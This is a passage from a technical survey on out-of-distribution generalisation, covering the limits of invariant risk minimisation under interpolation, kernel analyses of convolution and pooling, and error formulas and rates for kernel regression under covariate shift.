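Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal. That is fair for sentiment but less so for motor faults, where the best method gained eight points. But a user could not easily have known which method to pick, since the best method on the kitchen data came last on motor faults, behind ERM.

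### Why interpolation defeats a penalty

With the squared loss, a network that interpolates, meaning that it outputs exactly the right label for every training example, has zero training risk in every environment. No change to its final classifier could lower that risk, so the IRMv1 penalty is also zero. Neither the risk nor the penalty can be negative, so every interpolating network minimises the IRMv1 objective, including those that rely on spurious features.

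A different penalty or training rule might still lead to the right interpolating network. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that in some simple settings none can. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yμ_c + θyμ_s + noise.

The vector μ_c is the invariant signal and μ_s is the spurious one. They are perpendicular, and their directions are random and not given to the learner. The noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in each of d dimensions. Only θ, which lies between −1 and 1, changes between environments. The learner is given N₁ examples from an environment with θ = 1 and N₂ from one with a different value, θ₂, along with the environment each example came from. It outputs a linear classifier w, which predicts the sign of w·x. The classifier's robust error is its error rate at the worst possible θ.

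Two environments are enough to identify a single spurious feature when data are unlimited. It is difficult here because d is much larger than the number of examples, N = N₁ + N₂.

Wald and colleagues require an interpolating classifier to have a small positive margin γ, so that

y(w·x) / ‖w‖ > γσ√d

for every training example. This excludes classifiers that only just separate the data. Suppose that both environments have more than 65 examples, γ is at most 1/(4√N), and θ₂ is not too far below 0. For any target error, however small, there are then signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension for which three things hold, each with probability at least 99%:

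- a particular algorithm that does not interpolate has a robust error below the target;
- a simple average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label, interpolates with a margin above 1/(4√N);
- any learned classifier that interpolates with margin γ has a robust error of at least 50%.

The classifier w = μ_c is invariant and interpolates the training data, but the learner cannot find it because the data do not distinguish it from the many other classifiers that fit equally well.

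### The proof idea

The proof first shows that we can assume w is a weighted sum of the training examples, w = Σᵢ βᵢyᵢxᵢ. Any other component would be chosen without knowledge of the two signal directions, so in a high-dimensional space it would be almost perpendicular to both.

We scale the problem so that w and a typical noise vector both have length 1. Because the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular and the signals are much weaker than the noise, the classifier's output on an example depends almost entirely on that example's own weight, βᵢ. In effect, the classifier memorises each example by its noise, and a margin of γ requires every βᵢ to be at least about γ.

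Let B₁ and B₂ be the total weights on the two environments, and take θ₂ = 0, so that the second environment contains no spurious signal. Then

w·μ_c ≈ (B₁ + B₂)‖μ_c‖² and w·μ_s ≈ B₁‖μ_s‖².

An invariant classifier would need B₁ = 0, but memorising the first environment makes B₁ at least N₁γ. B₂ cannot be made arbitrarily large to offset this, because w has length 1, which limits B₂ to about √N₂. If w·μ_s is at least as large as w·μ_c, then at θ = −1 the spurious signal cancels or outweighs the invariant one, and the error rate is at least 50%.

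Suppose N₁ = 800, N₂ = 100 and γ = 1/120. Then B₁ is at least 6.7 and B₂ is at most 10, so at least 40% of the weight is on the first environment. If we ignore the constants in the proof, the classifier fails when ‖μ_s‖² is at least 2.5 times ‖μ_c‖². With a smaller margin, the spurious signal must be stronger for the proof to work.

With the same numbers, the theorem requires θ₂ to be above about −0.04. If the spurious signal clearly reverses in the second environment, positive weights on all the examples can cancel it. The theorem covers every θ₂ only when the second environment is far smaller than the first. With the stated constants, the first environment needs more than 300,000 examples when the second has 66.

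### A method in two stages

Wald and colleagues' algorithm splits the data from each environment in half. It uses one half to compute a classifier for each environment, w₁ and w₂, by multiplying each example by its label and averaging the results. It then uses the other half to choose the coefficients v₁ and v₂ of a combined classifier, v₁w₁ + v₂w₂. This classifier must give examples with label +1 the same average output in both environments and, within that constraint, agree with the labels as strongly as possible.

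For example, suppose θ₂ = 0.5. Apart from noise, w₁ is μ_c + μ_s and w₂ is μ_c + 0.5μ_s. The constraint leads to v₁ = −0.5 and v₂ = 1, which gives

(μ_c + 0.5μ_s) − 0.5(μ_c + μ_s) = 0.5μ_c.

The combination no longer contains the spurious signal, and it gives negative weight to the first environment's examples, so it does not memorise them. The second stage fits only two numbers, using fresh data, so it cannot satisfy the constraint by memorising noise either.

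Wald and colleagues compared the two-stage method with ERM, IRMv1 and four other methods from DomainBed in simulations with N₁ = 800, N₂ = 100, θ₂ = 0 and a spurious signal twice as long as the invariant one. In low dimensions, the invariance methods had a much lower robust error than ERM. Once d passed about 100, they began to interpolate, and as d grew further their robust error approached ERM's. IRMv1 became almost identical to ERM. The two-stage method did not interpolate and remained robust.

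They also used Waterbirds, an image dataset in which waterbirds appear mostly on water backgrounds and landbirds mostly on land. They trained linear classifiers on random features computed from a fixed, pre-trained network, and varied the number of features d. For fairness, the false negative rate had to be similar on both backgrounds. An ordinary penalty on the difference worked when the classifier had too few features to fit the training data exactly, but stopped working from about 1,000 features. In the two-stage method, the same penalty reduced the difference by 20% on average, whatever the number of features. This supports the theory outside the Gaussian model, although most of the difference remained.

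### How much of the benchmark record this explains

The theorem explains why a penalty can work in a small model but fail in a large one. It is also consistent with the success of IRMv1 in the text experiments of Grunenwald and colleagues, who trained only a linear layer, which had little capacity to memorise the training data.

Fitting the training data exactly does not explain the results on Coloured MNIST. In the original experiment, neither ERM nor IRM came close to doing so. In DomainBed, oracle selection found IRM networks with 70.2% accuracy, so training could produce fairly robust networks, and the main obstacle was choosing them.

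The evidence on the photo datasets is inconclusive. A fine-tuned ResNet-50 may well interpolate a few thousand photos, but DomainBed's test accuracies do not show whether it did. IRM also failed to help consistently in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, which kept the pre-trained network fixed and so left far fewer weights for memorising. If one rule is right in every environment, an invariance penalty can improve little, whether or not the network interpolates.

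The theorem also depends on the two signals having random directions, so that no direction is more likely than another. Real architectures, such as convolutional networks, learn some patterns more easily than others. This could help or hurt, depending on whether the easier patterns are the invariant ones. Wald and colleagues suggest that architectures with built-in invariances might offer lessons, but leave the connection to future work.

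Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, instead blame a shortage of training environments, since no DomainBed dataset has more than six. They prove that in the worst case, the number of environments must grow as the permitted excess error shrinks, even with unlimited data from each. In that case, each environment draws its own label for every possible input, so it provides only one observation per input. This describes PACS poorly, because a dog in PACS is labelled a dog in every style.

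Their experiments used Coloured MNIST, with p, the probability that colour disagrees with the label, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each training environment and set to 0.5 for the test environment. As the number of training environments rose from 4 to 192, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 74.4% for ERM and from 55.0% to 72.9% for IRM, with ERM ahead throughout. With many environments, colour agrees with the label about half the time in the pooled data, so relying on colour does not help ERM predict the label.

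### When ERM comes close to an invariant predictor

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that ERM does well when the training environments differ strongly. They trained networks on Coloured MNIST with two pairs of training environments and tested them at p = 0.9.

| Training environments | ERM | IRM | ERM on greyscale images |
|---|---|---|---|
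| p = 0.1 and 0.2 | 28.3% | 15.2% | 64.5% |
| p = 0.1 and 0.5 | 49.5% | 57.4% | 64.5% |

The greater difference between environments helped both methods, but it also made colour less useful on average. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled images for the first pair and 70% for the second, while shape agrees in 75%, so ERM's objective favours shape over colour only with the second pair. Even with that pair, ERM was far from invariant to colour. When Zheng and Teng swapped the colours of test images with p = 0.1, ERM's accuracy fell from 76% to 44%, and IRM's from 64% to 54%.

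Their regression example separates the two explanations. A label with noise variance 1 has a cause z₁ and an effect z₂, where z₂ is the label plus noise of variance c. One dataset has three environments, with c equal to 1, 2 and 3, and the other has thirty, with c running from 1 to 30. ERM comes much closer to the true model on the second dataset. Pooled least squares gives z₂ a weight of 1/(1 + c̄), where c̄ is the average of c, so the weight falls from 0.33 to 0.06. But a single environment with c = 15.5 would also give 0.06, so the improvement comes from making the spurious feature z₂ noisier and doesn't require differences between environments.

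Zheng and Teng's general theorems cannot be correct as stated, because they bound the error of every possible estimator, including one that always gives the wrong answer. We can safely draw the more limited conclusion that ERM approaches an invariant predictor when, in the pooled data, the spurious features add little information about the label beyond what the invariant features provide.

### Using the environment when making predictions

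Sometimes no single rule works well in every environment. Zhu and colleagues study this case, which they call posterior drift, a form of concept shift. They give the model a description of the environment along with each input, both in training and in use, instead of looking for an invariant predictor.

Suppose two equally large groups of people read the same sentence, and 90% of one group and 10% of the other call it positive. A model that sees only the sentence is wrong half the time, whatever it answers. A model that also sees a description of the reader's group can be wrong only 10% of the time. Zhu and colleagues prove that adding such descriptions lowers the lowest achievable error by at least γε/2, where γ is the smallest gap in probability between the best and second-best labels, given the input and the description, and ε is the probability that two random descriptions for the same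 input have different best labels. In the example, γ is 0.8 and ε is 0.5, so the guaranteed gain is 20 percentage points and the actual gain is 40.

If the same classifier is best in every environment, a description of the environment cannot lower the achievable error, but it may still help a model that is too simple to represent that classifier. The PACS results are consistent with this. A short description of the image's style raised accuracy from 91.7% to 93.3% with a small pre-trained DINOv3 model but made no difference with the large version of CLIP.

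The gains were uneven on tasks where people really do label differently. Zhu and colleagues predicted the star ratings of product reviews, and adding 20 other reviews by the same person raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4% for new reviewers. On sentences whose sentiment annotators often disagreed about, adding a profile of the annotator raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%, while IRM reached 48.1%. The profiles had a dozen fields, including age, income, region and politics. They may have come close to identifying individual annotators, so this gain might be smaller with coarser profiles.

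On Coloured MNIST, an invariant predictor that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in the test environment, whereas reversing the colour rule would be right 90% of the time. Unlabelled test images would reveal the reversal, because the colour matches the label suggested by the digit's shape in only 30% of them, compared with 70% and 65% of images in the two training environments. But a model trained only on those two environments would have to extrapolate from 70% and 65% to 30%, and nothing in its training data guarantees that it would do so correctly.

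## Convolutional kernels: what theory proves when training and test data match

Unlike the results so far, kernel theory can show how many fewer training examples a simple convolutional network needs than a fully connected one, as long as the source and target distributions are the same. *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods* (Misiakiewicz and Mei, 2022) gives an exact answer for one convolutional layer.

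### Building the kernel

The inputs are one-dimensional "images" of d pixels arranged in a circle. Each pixel is +1 or −1, and all 2^d images are equally likely. The patch x₍ₖ₎ consists of the q consecutive pixels starting at pixel k.

The network applies the same filters to every patch, passes the results through a nonlinearity, averages them over ω neighbouring positions (average pooling) and takes a weighted sum. With infinitely many filters, its neural tangent kernel depends on a single function h, which gives the similarity of two patches u and v as h(u·v/q). The architecture determines which patches the kernel compares:

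- The fully connected kernel compares whole images: h(x·y/d).
- The local kernel compares patches at the same position: (1/d) Σₖ h(x₍ₖ₎·y₍ₖ₎/q).
- The pooled kernel also compares patches at nearby positions: (1/dω) Σₖ Σₛ,ₛ′ h(x₍ₖ₊ₛ₎·y₍ₖ₊ₛ′₎/q), where s and s′ run from 1 to ω.

With ω = 1, the pooled kernel is the local kernel. With ω = d, called global pooling, it compares every patch of one image with every patch of the other, so shifting either image leaves the kernel's value unchanged. The local kernel lacks this invariance. Its network shares filters across positions but has separate output weights for each position, so it can learn a different rule at each one.

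### Eigenfunctions

The eigenfunctions of the fully connected and local kernels are products of pixels, such as x₁x₂ or x₃x₄x₆. Different products are uncorrelated when all images are equally likely. For example, x₁x₂ times x₂x₃ is x₁x₃, because x₂² = 1, and x₁x₃ averages to 0.

A small case shows where the eigenvalues come from. Take patches of three pixels and h(t) = t². Then

h(u·v/3) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + u₃v₃)²/9 = 1/3 + (2/9)(u₁u₂·v₁v₂ + u₁u₃·v₁v₃ + u₂u₃·v₂v₃),

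so each product of two pixels in the patch has eigenvalue 2/9. The local kernel averages this over positions. Two patches contain both x₁ and x₂, one contains both x₁ and x₃, and none contains both x₁ and x₄. The eigenvalues of x₁x₂, x₁x₃ and x₁x₄ are therefore 4/(9d), 2/(9d) and 0.

In general, a product of ℓ pixels has eigenvalue rξ_ℓ/d, where r is the number of patches that contain all ℓ pixels and ξ_ℓ is typically of order q^(−ℓ). If no patch contains all the pixels, the eigenvalue is zero and the local kernel cannot learn the product from any number of examples. With d = 30 and q = 10, excluding these products reduces the dimension of the kernel's function space from about a billion to 15,361.

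Pooling combines the shifted copies of a product. Two functions of 30 pixels illustrate the effect:

f_same = (x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄ + x₃x₄x₅ + …)/√30
f_alt = (−x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄ − x₃x₄x₅ + …)/√30.

Each sum has 30 terms and runs once around the circle. Both functions are eigenfunctions of the local kernel with the same eigenvalue. Pooling multiplies the eigenvalue of a pattern that completes j waves around the circle by

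κ_j = 1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/ω) cos(2πjk/d), with k running from 1 to ω − 1.

For ω = 5 this factor is 5 for f_same and 0.2 for f_alt. The factors always average to 1, so pooling cannot make some functions easier to learn without making others harder. Global pooling multiplies the eigenvalue of f_same by 30 and reduces that of f_alt to 0.

### How many examples each kernel needs

With n examples, kernel ridge regression multiplies the part of the true function that lies along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue μ by approximately

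μ / (μ + λ_eff/n).

λ_eff is the ridge penalty λ plus the sum of the eigenvalues too small for their eigenfunctions to be learned from n examples. In this setting λ_eff stays of order 1, so learning an eigenfunction takes well over 1/μ examples. The table applies this to a target of degree ℓ that is unchanged by shifts and is a sum of functions of single patches. The last two columns are for f_same, with d = 30, q = 10, ω = 5 and h(t) = 0.2(t + t² + t³ + t⁴ + t⁵).

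| Kernel | Order of examples needed | Value for f_same | Eigenvalue of f_same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | d^ℓ | 27,000 | 0.00006 |
| Local | dq^(ℓ−1) | 3,000 | 0.0006 |
| Fully connected, global pooling | d^(ℓ−1) | 900 | 0.0017 |
| Local, pooling over ω positions | dq^(ℓ−1)/ω | 600 | 0.0029 |
| Local, global pooling | q^(ℓ−1) | 100 | 0.017 |

The formulas leave out constant factors and apply in the limit where d and q both grow. For pooling over ω positions, Misiakiewicz and Mei proved the result only for a simplified kernel whose pooling regions do not overlap.

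They tested the predictions by simulation with these settings. On f_same, the ranking of the five kernels by number of examples needed matched the prediction. On f_alt, the fully connected and local kernels did exactly as well as on f_same, while the kernel with pooling over five positions did worse. Both kernels with global pooling did no better than always predicting 0, because they can represent only functions that don't change when the input is shifted.

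The size of the image determines whether locality or pooling saves more examples. With 30 pixels, global pooling alone needs 900 examples and locality alone needs 3,000. With 1,000 pixels and the same patches, global pooling alone needs a million and locality alone needs 100,000.

The shrinkage formula also implies that test error is lowest at λ = 0, where the model fits the training data exactly, because the many small eigenvalues already act as a ridge penalty. But in the theorem of Wald and colleagues, exact fitting leads to poor performance in the worst environment. The two results are compatible because the shrinkage formula concerns the average error on new images from the training distribution.

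### Symmetry as a saving

Global pooling makes a kernel invariant to shifts. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, calculate how much building in more general symmetries reduces the number of training examples needed when the target function has the same symmetry. For cyclic shifts, the reduction is a factor of d, the number of pixels. For example, a 30-pixel image has 4,060 products of three different pixels, but these form only 136 groups of shifted copies, so an invariant function has about 30 times fewer coefficients to learn.

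The saving can be smaller than the number of transformations. Signals made of d Fourier components have infinitely many possible shifts, but the saving is still of order d. For square images that can shift only horizontally, it is of order √d.

Mei and colleagues also compare two other ways to use a known symmetry. Adding every shifted copy of each training image to the data gives exactly the same predictor as building the symmetry into the kernel, but takes more computation. Training an ordinary kernel and then averaging its predictions over all shifts gives almost no improvement. The ordinary kernel learns only the low-degree part of the target, which is already invariant, and averaging cannot supply the high-degree part.

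The invariant kernel needed far fewer examples than the ordinary kernel to reach the same error on MNIST digits when every training and test image was shifted by a random amount. This advantage grew as the images kept more of their Fourier components, then levelled off, probably because the added components varied little between images. Since the training images were shifted too, this was not a test on a new distribution.

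### Two layers

A one-layer kernel can only add up functions of single patches. It could respond to an eye anywhere in a picture, but not specifically to two eyes a certain distance apart. *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models* (Bietti, 2021) studies kernels with a second layer, whose patches consist of first-layer outputs. If the second layer uses h(t) = t², the function space consists of sums of functions of pairs of patches. Pooling after the first layer penalises functions that depend on the exact distance between the two patches, and pooling after the second penalises functions that depend on the pair's position in the image.

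Bietti bounds the error for a target that sums the same function g over all pairs of patches in a signal with d positions. Each bound below also includes a constant and the norm of g.

| Pooling after layer 1 | Pooling after layer 2 | Second-layer patch | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Whole signal | d^2.5/√n |
| None | Global | Whole signal | d²/√n |
| Global | Global | Whole signal | d/√n |
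| Global | None or global | One position | 1/√n |

With ten positions, the first bound is 316 times the last. Since the bounds shrink only as 1/√n, the first would need 100,000 times as many examples to match the last. However, these are upper bounds, so the true difference may be smaller. The table also covers only the most favourable case for pooling, in which patches at different positions have almost no similarity on average.

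Bietti's experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A kernel with one nonlinear layer reached 80.9% accuracy, and one with two layers reached 87.9%, or 86.9% when the second layer used a quadratic function. With only 10,000 training images, a kernel without pooling stayed below 40%, while kernels with pooling reached about 80%. Misiakiewicz and Mei put the accuracy of the best convolutional networks of the time at 99%, so these kernels leave out something important.

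### When the filters are learned

These results leave out feature learning, among other things. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) lists as an open question whether networks can discover structure such as locality or invariance from data without having it built in. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, answer a narrower question about networks that learn their filters. Their inputs are Gaussian, with P positions and D features at each, and a fixed convolutional network labels them. Two other networks learn from these labels by stochastic gradient descent, with a new example at every step. One shares its filter across positions, and the other, called locally connected, has a separate filter for each.

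When D is large and the positions are uncorrelated, both networks follow the same path from matching starting points, but the locally connected one needs exactly P times as many examples. The number of examples a convolutional network needs is proportional to D if its filter is the right size, and rises to about D log D if the filter is too large.

Correlations between positions, which are strong in photographs, can reduce the advantage of weight sharing. When both networks train on noisy labels with the same small learning rate, the convolutional network ends with a higher error than the locally connected one, and the gap widens as the correlation grows. If each network's learning rate suits the length of training, the locally connected network has the lower error in short runs and the convolutional network has the lower error in long runs. How much an architecture helps therefore depends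 on the input distribution, even when training and test data match.

### Where the proofs use the training distribution

Misiakiewicz and Mei derive their sample sizes from a general theorem in Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*. Applying it requires the eigenfunctions, which they can write down only because the input distribution is so symmetric. If neighbouring pixels instead agreed 90% of the time, x₁x₂ would average 0.8, so it would no longer be orthogonal to the constant function, and the eigenfunctions would no longer be simple products.

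Ridge regression depends on averages of φ_jφ_k over the training examples, where φ_j and φ_k are eigenfunctions scaled to have mean square 1. The proof replaces these with averages over the whole distribution, which are 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. This requires that the eigenfunctions being learned do not take huge values on rare inputs that a sample could miss, a condition called hypercontractivity. The rest of the kernel, which has small eigenvalues, acts like an extra ridge penalty, provided that the similarity it assigns between an input and itself is the same for nearly every input. For the local kernel, this similarity is exactly constant, because the square of a product of ±1 pixels is always 1.

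The last step is to compute the test error. If the true function has coefficients c_j and the predictor has coefficients a_j, the mean squared difference between them is

Σⱼ (a_j − c_j)².

The errors simply add up, one eigenfunction at a time, because the test distribution is the one under which the eigenfunctions are uncorrelated.

### What fails when the test distribution changes

Changing only the test distribution does not affect the fitted predictor, so the shrinkage formula still describes its coefficients. But the test error is no longer a sum of separate errors, one for each φ_j. It also depends on the averages of φ_jφ_k under the target distribution, which form an overlap matrix.

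A predictor that has learned nothing and always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of 1 under the training distribution, whether the true function is f_same or f_alt. Under a covariate shift to brighter images, in which each pixel is independently +1 with probability 0.9, its error rises to 9.7 for f_same and falls to 0.28 for f_alt. Most products of three neighbouring pixels are +1 on bright images, so the terms of f_same reinforce one another and those of f_alt largely cancel.

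The approximation may also fail. The theorem guarantees that the difference between the fitted predictor and the shrinkage formula is small on average over all images. Only one image in 1,024 has ten given pixels all equal to +1, so if the target contains only such images, the mean squared difference could be up to 1,024 times as large.

If the kernel and the true function are both exactly invariant to translations of the image, translating a test image does not change the error. This follows from the symmetry and doesn't require the sample-size theorems. It does not cover other changes, such as changes in brightness.

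Less exact methods have the same restriction. Bietti's bounds hold for any input distribution and don't require explicit eigenfunctions, but they also apply to error under the distribution that produced the training data.

### Several environments and other objectives

Each environment has its own eigenfunctions. Suppose x₁ and x₂ agree 90% of the time in one environment and 10% of the time in another. Their product averages 0.8 in the first, −0.8 in the second and 0 in the pooled data. The constant function and x₁x₂ are therefore orthogonal in the pooled data but not in either environment, so errors in their coefficients contribute separately to the pooled risk but interact in each environment's risk. Invariance penalties and worst-case objectives depend on these per-environment risks.

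The theorem also assumes that the labels come from a single function plus independent noise. In Coloured MNIST, the function that gives the mean label for each shape and colour differs between environments. At best, the theorem could describe how quickly a kernel learns the average of these functions, and ERM fails there because it learns that average.

With the squared loss, the predictor is a linear function of the labels, with weights (K + λI)⁻¹y, so the proof can analyse the signal and the noise separately. The cross-entropy solution is not linear in the labels and has no such formula.

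An IRMv1 penalty causes difficulties even with the squared loss. In an environment where the φ_j are uncorrelated, the penalty is proportional to

[Σⱼ a_j(a_j − c_j)]².

Squaring the sum multiplies together the terms for different eigenfunctions, so the best value of each coefficient depends on all the others. The shrinkage formula no longer applies, because it treats each eigenfunction separately.

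## Kernel regression when the test inputs shift

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for how a shift in the test inputs changes the error of kernel regression. The formula applies to any kernel, including those of wide convolutional networks, and the architecture affects the error through the kernel's eigenfunctions and eigenvalues.

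### The overlap matrix and the error formula

Let φ_j be the eigenfunctions under the training distribution, μ_j their eigenvalues and c_j the coefficients of the true function. The labels are the true function plus noise of variance σ², and the learner fits n examples by kernel ridge regression with penalty λ. Averaged over all possible training sets, the predictor has coefficients L_j c_j, where

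L_j = nμ_j / (nμ_j + κ).

L_j is the learnability of φ_j, which runs from 0 to 1. The number κ is an effective penalty that satisfies

κ = λ + Σⱼ (1 − L_j)μ_j.

κ exceeds λ because eigenfunctions that the kernel has not yet learned act as an extra penalty. The previous section's λ_eff approximates κ when each eigenfunction is either almost fully learned or hardly learned. Since κ and the learnabilities depend on each other, a computer has to solve for them together.

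The test distribution enters only through the overlap matrix, whose entry O_jk is the average of φ_jφ_k over test inputs. Write u_j = (1 − L_j)c_j for the part of each coefficient that the average predictor misses. After some rearrangement, the formula of Canatar and colleagues for the expected squared error is

Σⱼₖ u_j u_k O_jk + [Σⱼ L_j² O_jj / (n − Σⱼ L_j²)] · (Σⱼ u_j² + σ²).

The first term is the squared bias, the error of the average predictor on test inputs. The second is the variance, which comes from differences between training sets. It is positive even when the labels contain no noise, because the unlearned part of the function disturbs the fit as noise does.

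Canatar and colleagues derived this with the replica method from statistical physics, which is not fully rigorous. The calculation needs the average of a logarithm, which is hard to obtain directly, so the method averages the product of several identical copies of the system, treats the number of copies as a real number, and lets it go to zero. The derivation also treats the predictor's output as Gaussian. Formally, it requires n to go to infinity, though Canatar and colleagues report accurate predictions with only a few examples.

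Misiakiewicz and Saeed proved the formula above in 2024 for the case where the training and test distributions match, and *The φ Curve* (2025) restates their result. *Learning between the peaks* (2026) notes that the proof's conditions are hard to check, because doing so generally requires the kernel's eigenfunctions. For ridge regression on linear features, *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (2024) derives the exact limiting risk under covariate shift, even when the training examples are correlated. It also shows that the training error is in general proportional to the test error only if the input covariances and the noise correlations match, so you cannot estimate the error after a shift simply by rescaling the training error.

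### A worked example

Take two independent standard Gaussian inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the kernel

k(x, x′) = x₁x₁′ + 0.1x₂x₂′.

The kernel's eigenfunctions are x₁ and x₂, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.1. The true function is x₁ + x₂, there is no noise, and the learner has 10 examples and a ridge penalty of 0.859. The learnabilities are then 10/11 and 1/2, which give κ = 0.859 + 1/11 + 0.05 = 1. The learner's average predictor is 0.91x₁ + 0.5x₂.

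| Test distribution | Predicted error |
|---|---|
| Same as training | 0.289 |
| x₂² four times as large on average | 1.061 |
| x₂² a quarter as large on average | 0.096 |
| x₁ and x₂ have correlation 0.8 | 0.362 |
| x₁ and x₂ have correlation −0.8 | 0.217 |

In the matched case, bias contributes 0.258 of the error, nearly all of it from x₂, and variance contributes 0.031. Doubling the spread of x₂ multiplies the bias from x₂ by four and halving the spread divides it by four, so a shift can reduce the error as well as increase it.

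In the last two rows, the averages of x₁² and x₂² match the training data, and only the off-diagonal overlap changes. The predictor underestimates both coefficients, so its two errors add up when x₁ and x₂ tend to have the same sign and partly cancel when they tend to have opposite signs. The same thing happened to f_same and f_alt on bright images.

With 100 examples and the same penalty, the predicted error falls to 0.007 for matched data and 0.026 when x₂ is twice as spread out at test time. The error is still about four times larger under the shift, but both errors go to zero as n grows, only because x₂ varies in the training data. If x₂ were always 0 there, its eigenvalue would be 0 and the learner could never find its coefficient.

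### A test on handwritten digits

Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on 1,000 MNIST images of eights and nines, which they treated as the complete set of possible inputs. A distribution is then a list of 1,000 probabilities, and a computer can find all the eigenfunctions from a table of similarities between the images. The training distribution gave every image the same probability. The researchers used gradient descent on the predicted error to find a test distribution with a low error, and gradient ascent to find one with a high error.

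They then measured the actual errors over 35 trials, both for kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel and for trained ReLU networks of depth 3 with 2,000 units in each hidden layer. The measurements agreed closely with the predictions for all three test distributions. The low-error test distribution gave high probability to images that mostly had low probability under the high-error one.

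This supports both the replica calculation and the kernel approximation for networks of that width. However, the distribution shift was mild, because every test image could also occur in training with the same label, and only the frequencies differed.

The formula can also help someone choose training data for a known test distribution. With 30 training examples and a uniform test distribution, it predicted that sampling more often from images near the centre of their class would reduce the error, and experiments confirmed this. But a training distribution chosen for a small sample could do worse than uniform sampling when the sample is larger.

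A linear model shows why. Suppose that 60 of 120 inputs affect the label, and that 40 of those 60 account for 99.5% of the function's variance on the test data, where all inputs vary equally. There is no noise and almost no ridge penalty. If M inputs vary in training and n is at most M, the formula reduces to

error = (1 − n/M) · A + (1 − A),

where A is the share of the function's variance that comes from those M inputs. With 30 examples, varying all 60 relevant inputs gives an error of 0.50, while varying only the 40 important ones gives 0.25. With 60 examples, varying all of them brings the error to 0, and varying only 40 leaves it at 0.005 forever.

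### Rates when the likelihood ratio is bounded

Computing the error this way requires knowing the true function. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2022) instead bounds the error for every true function of limited norm, and describes the shift by a single number derived from the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x), where q is the target density and p is the source density.

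If this ratio never exceeds B, the average of any squared error under the target is at most B times its average under the source. For example, suppose a group of patients makes up 0.1% of the source and 1% of the target, and the mix of patients within the group, and among everyone else, is the same in both. Then B is 10, and the target error is at most ten times the source error.

Ma and colleagues improve on this simple argument by adjusting the ridge penalty. With high probability, the target error of ordinary, unweighted kernel ridge regression is at most

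4λB‖f‖² + 80σ²B · (log n / n) · Σⱼ μ_j/(μ_j + λB).

Here f is the true function, the μ_j are eigenvalues under the target distribution, and λ is the penalty per training example. The first term bounds the bias and grows with λ, while the second bounds the variance and shrinks with λ. If the eigenvalues fall like 1/j², the best λ shrinks as B grows. Raising B from 1 to 8 halves the best λ and multiplies the bound by four, whereas the simple argument gives a factor of eight. If only a fixed number of eigenvalues are non-zero, the λ that gives the best rate does not depend on B.

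They also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. The learner needs only an upper bound on the likelihood ratio, not its value at each point.

Empirical risk minimisation over functions of limited norm lacks this guarantee, even if the limit equals the norm of the true function. Without a shift, it and ridge regression are equally good in the worst case. For eigenvalues that fall at least as fast as 1/j², Ma and colleagues construct shifts under which the constrained method's error is at least of order B³/n². If B grows like n^(2/3), this error never goes to zero, while that of ridge regression falls like n^(−2/9), up to logarithms. In their simulations, good ridge solutions had a much larger norm than the true function. Shrinking the function class to tighten the Ben-David bound can therefore make the learned predictor worse on the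 target.

### Rates when the ratio is unbounded

Many ordinary shifts have no finite B. If the source is Gaussian with variance 0.9 and the target is Gaussian with variance 1, the likelihood ratio grows without limit in the tails. Ma and colleagues therefore also consider shifts where the mean square of the ratio under the source is at most V². This mean square is only 1.006 in the Gaussian example, but it becomes infinite when the source variance drops to half the target variance.

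For this case, the method weights each training example by its likelihood ratio but caps the weights at V√n so that a few examples cannot dominate. The table gives the resulting rates, without constants, for a true function of norm 1. The rates for capped weights also assume that the eigenfunctions are bounded and that the noise is not too small.

| Kernel | Ratio at most B, unweighted | Mean square at most V², capped weights |
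|---|---|---|
| D non-zero eigenvalues | σ²BD log n / n | σ²V²D log³ n / n |
| Eigenvalues falling like j^(−2α) | (σ²B log n / n)^(2α/(2α+1)) | (σ²V² log³ n / n)^(2α/(2α+1)) |

V² can be far smaller than B. In the example of the rare patient group, B is 10 but the mean square of the ratio is only 1.08, because few patients have a high ratio. This suggests that reweighting should help, but the logarithms can cancel the advantage at realistic sample sizes. With 10,000 examples, B log n is about 92 and V² log³ n is about 840, so the guarantee for the weighted method is weaker, leaving aside the unknown constants. The rates describe very large samples and do not settle which method is better for a given dataset.

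### When reweighting helps

Reweighting helps most clearly when the function space does not contain the true function. Suppose the true function is x² and the learner can only fit a line through the origin, wx. In the source, x is 1 in 90% of examples and 2 in the rest, and in the target these frequencies are reversed. Least squares on the source gives w = 1.31, which has a mean squared error of 1.73 on the target. Weighting the source examples to match the target frequencies gives w = 1.97 and an error of 0.10. More source data would not close this gap, because no line through the origin fits both points, and the best slope depends on how often each point occurs.

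If the learner can represent x², the compromise is unnecessary, and both methods converge to the right function. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) establishes this distinction for kernel ridge regression. It adds that highly flexible models depend less on reweighting because they come close to containing the true function.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *High-Dimensional Kernel Methods under Covariate Shift*, study the case where the number of inputs grows in proportion to the number of examples. With W as the diagonal matrix of weights, the weighted ridge solution is

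α = (K + λW⁻¹)⁻¹y.

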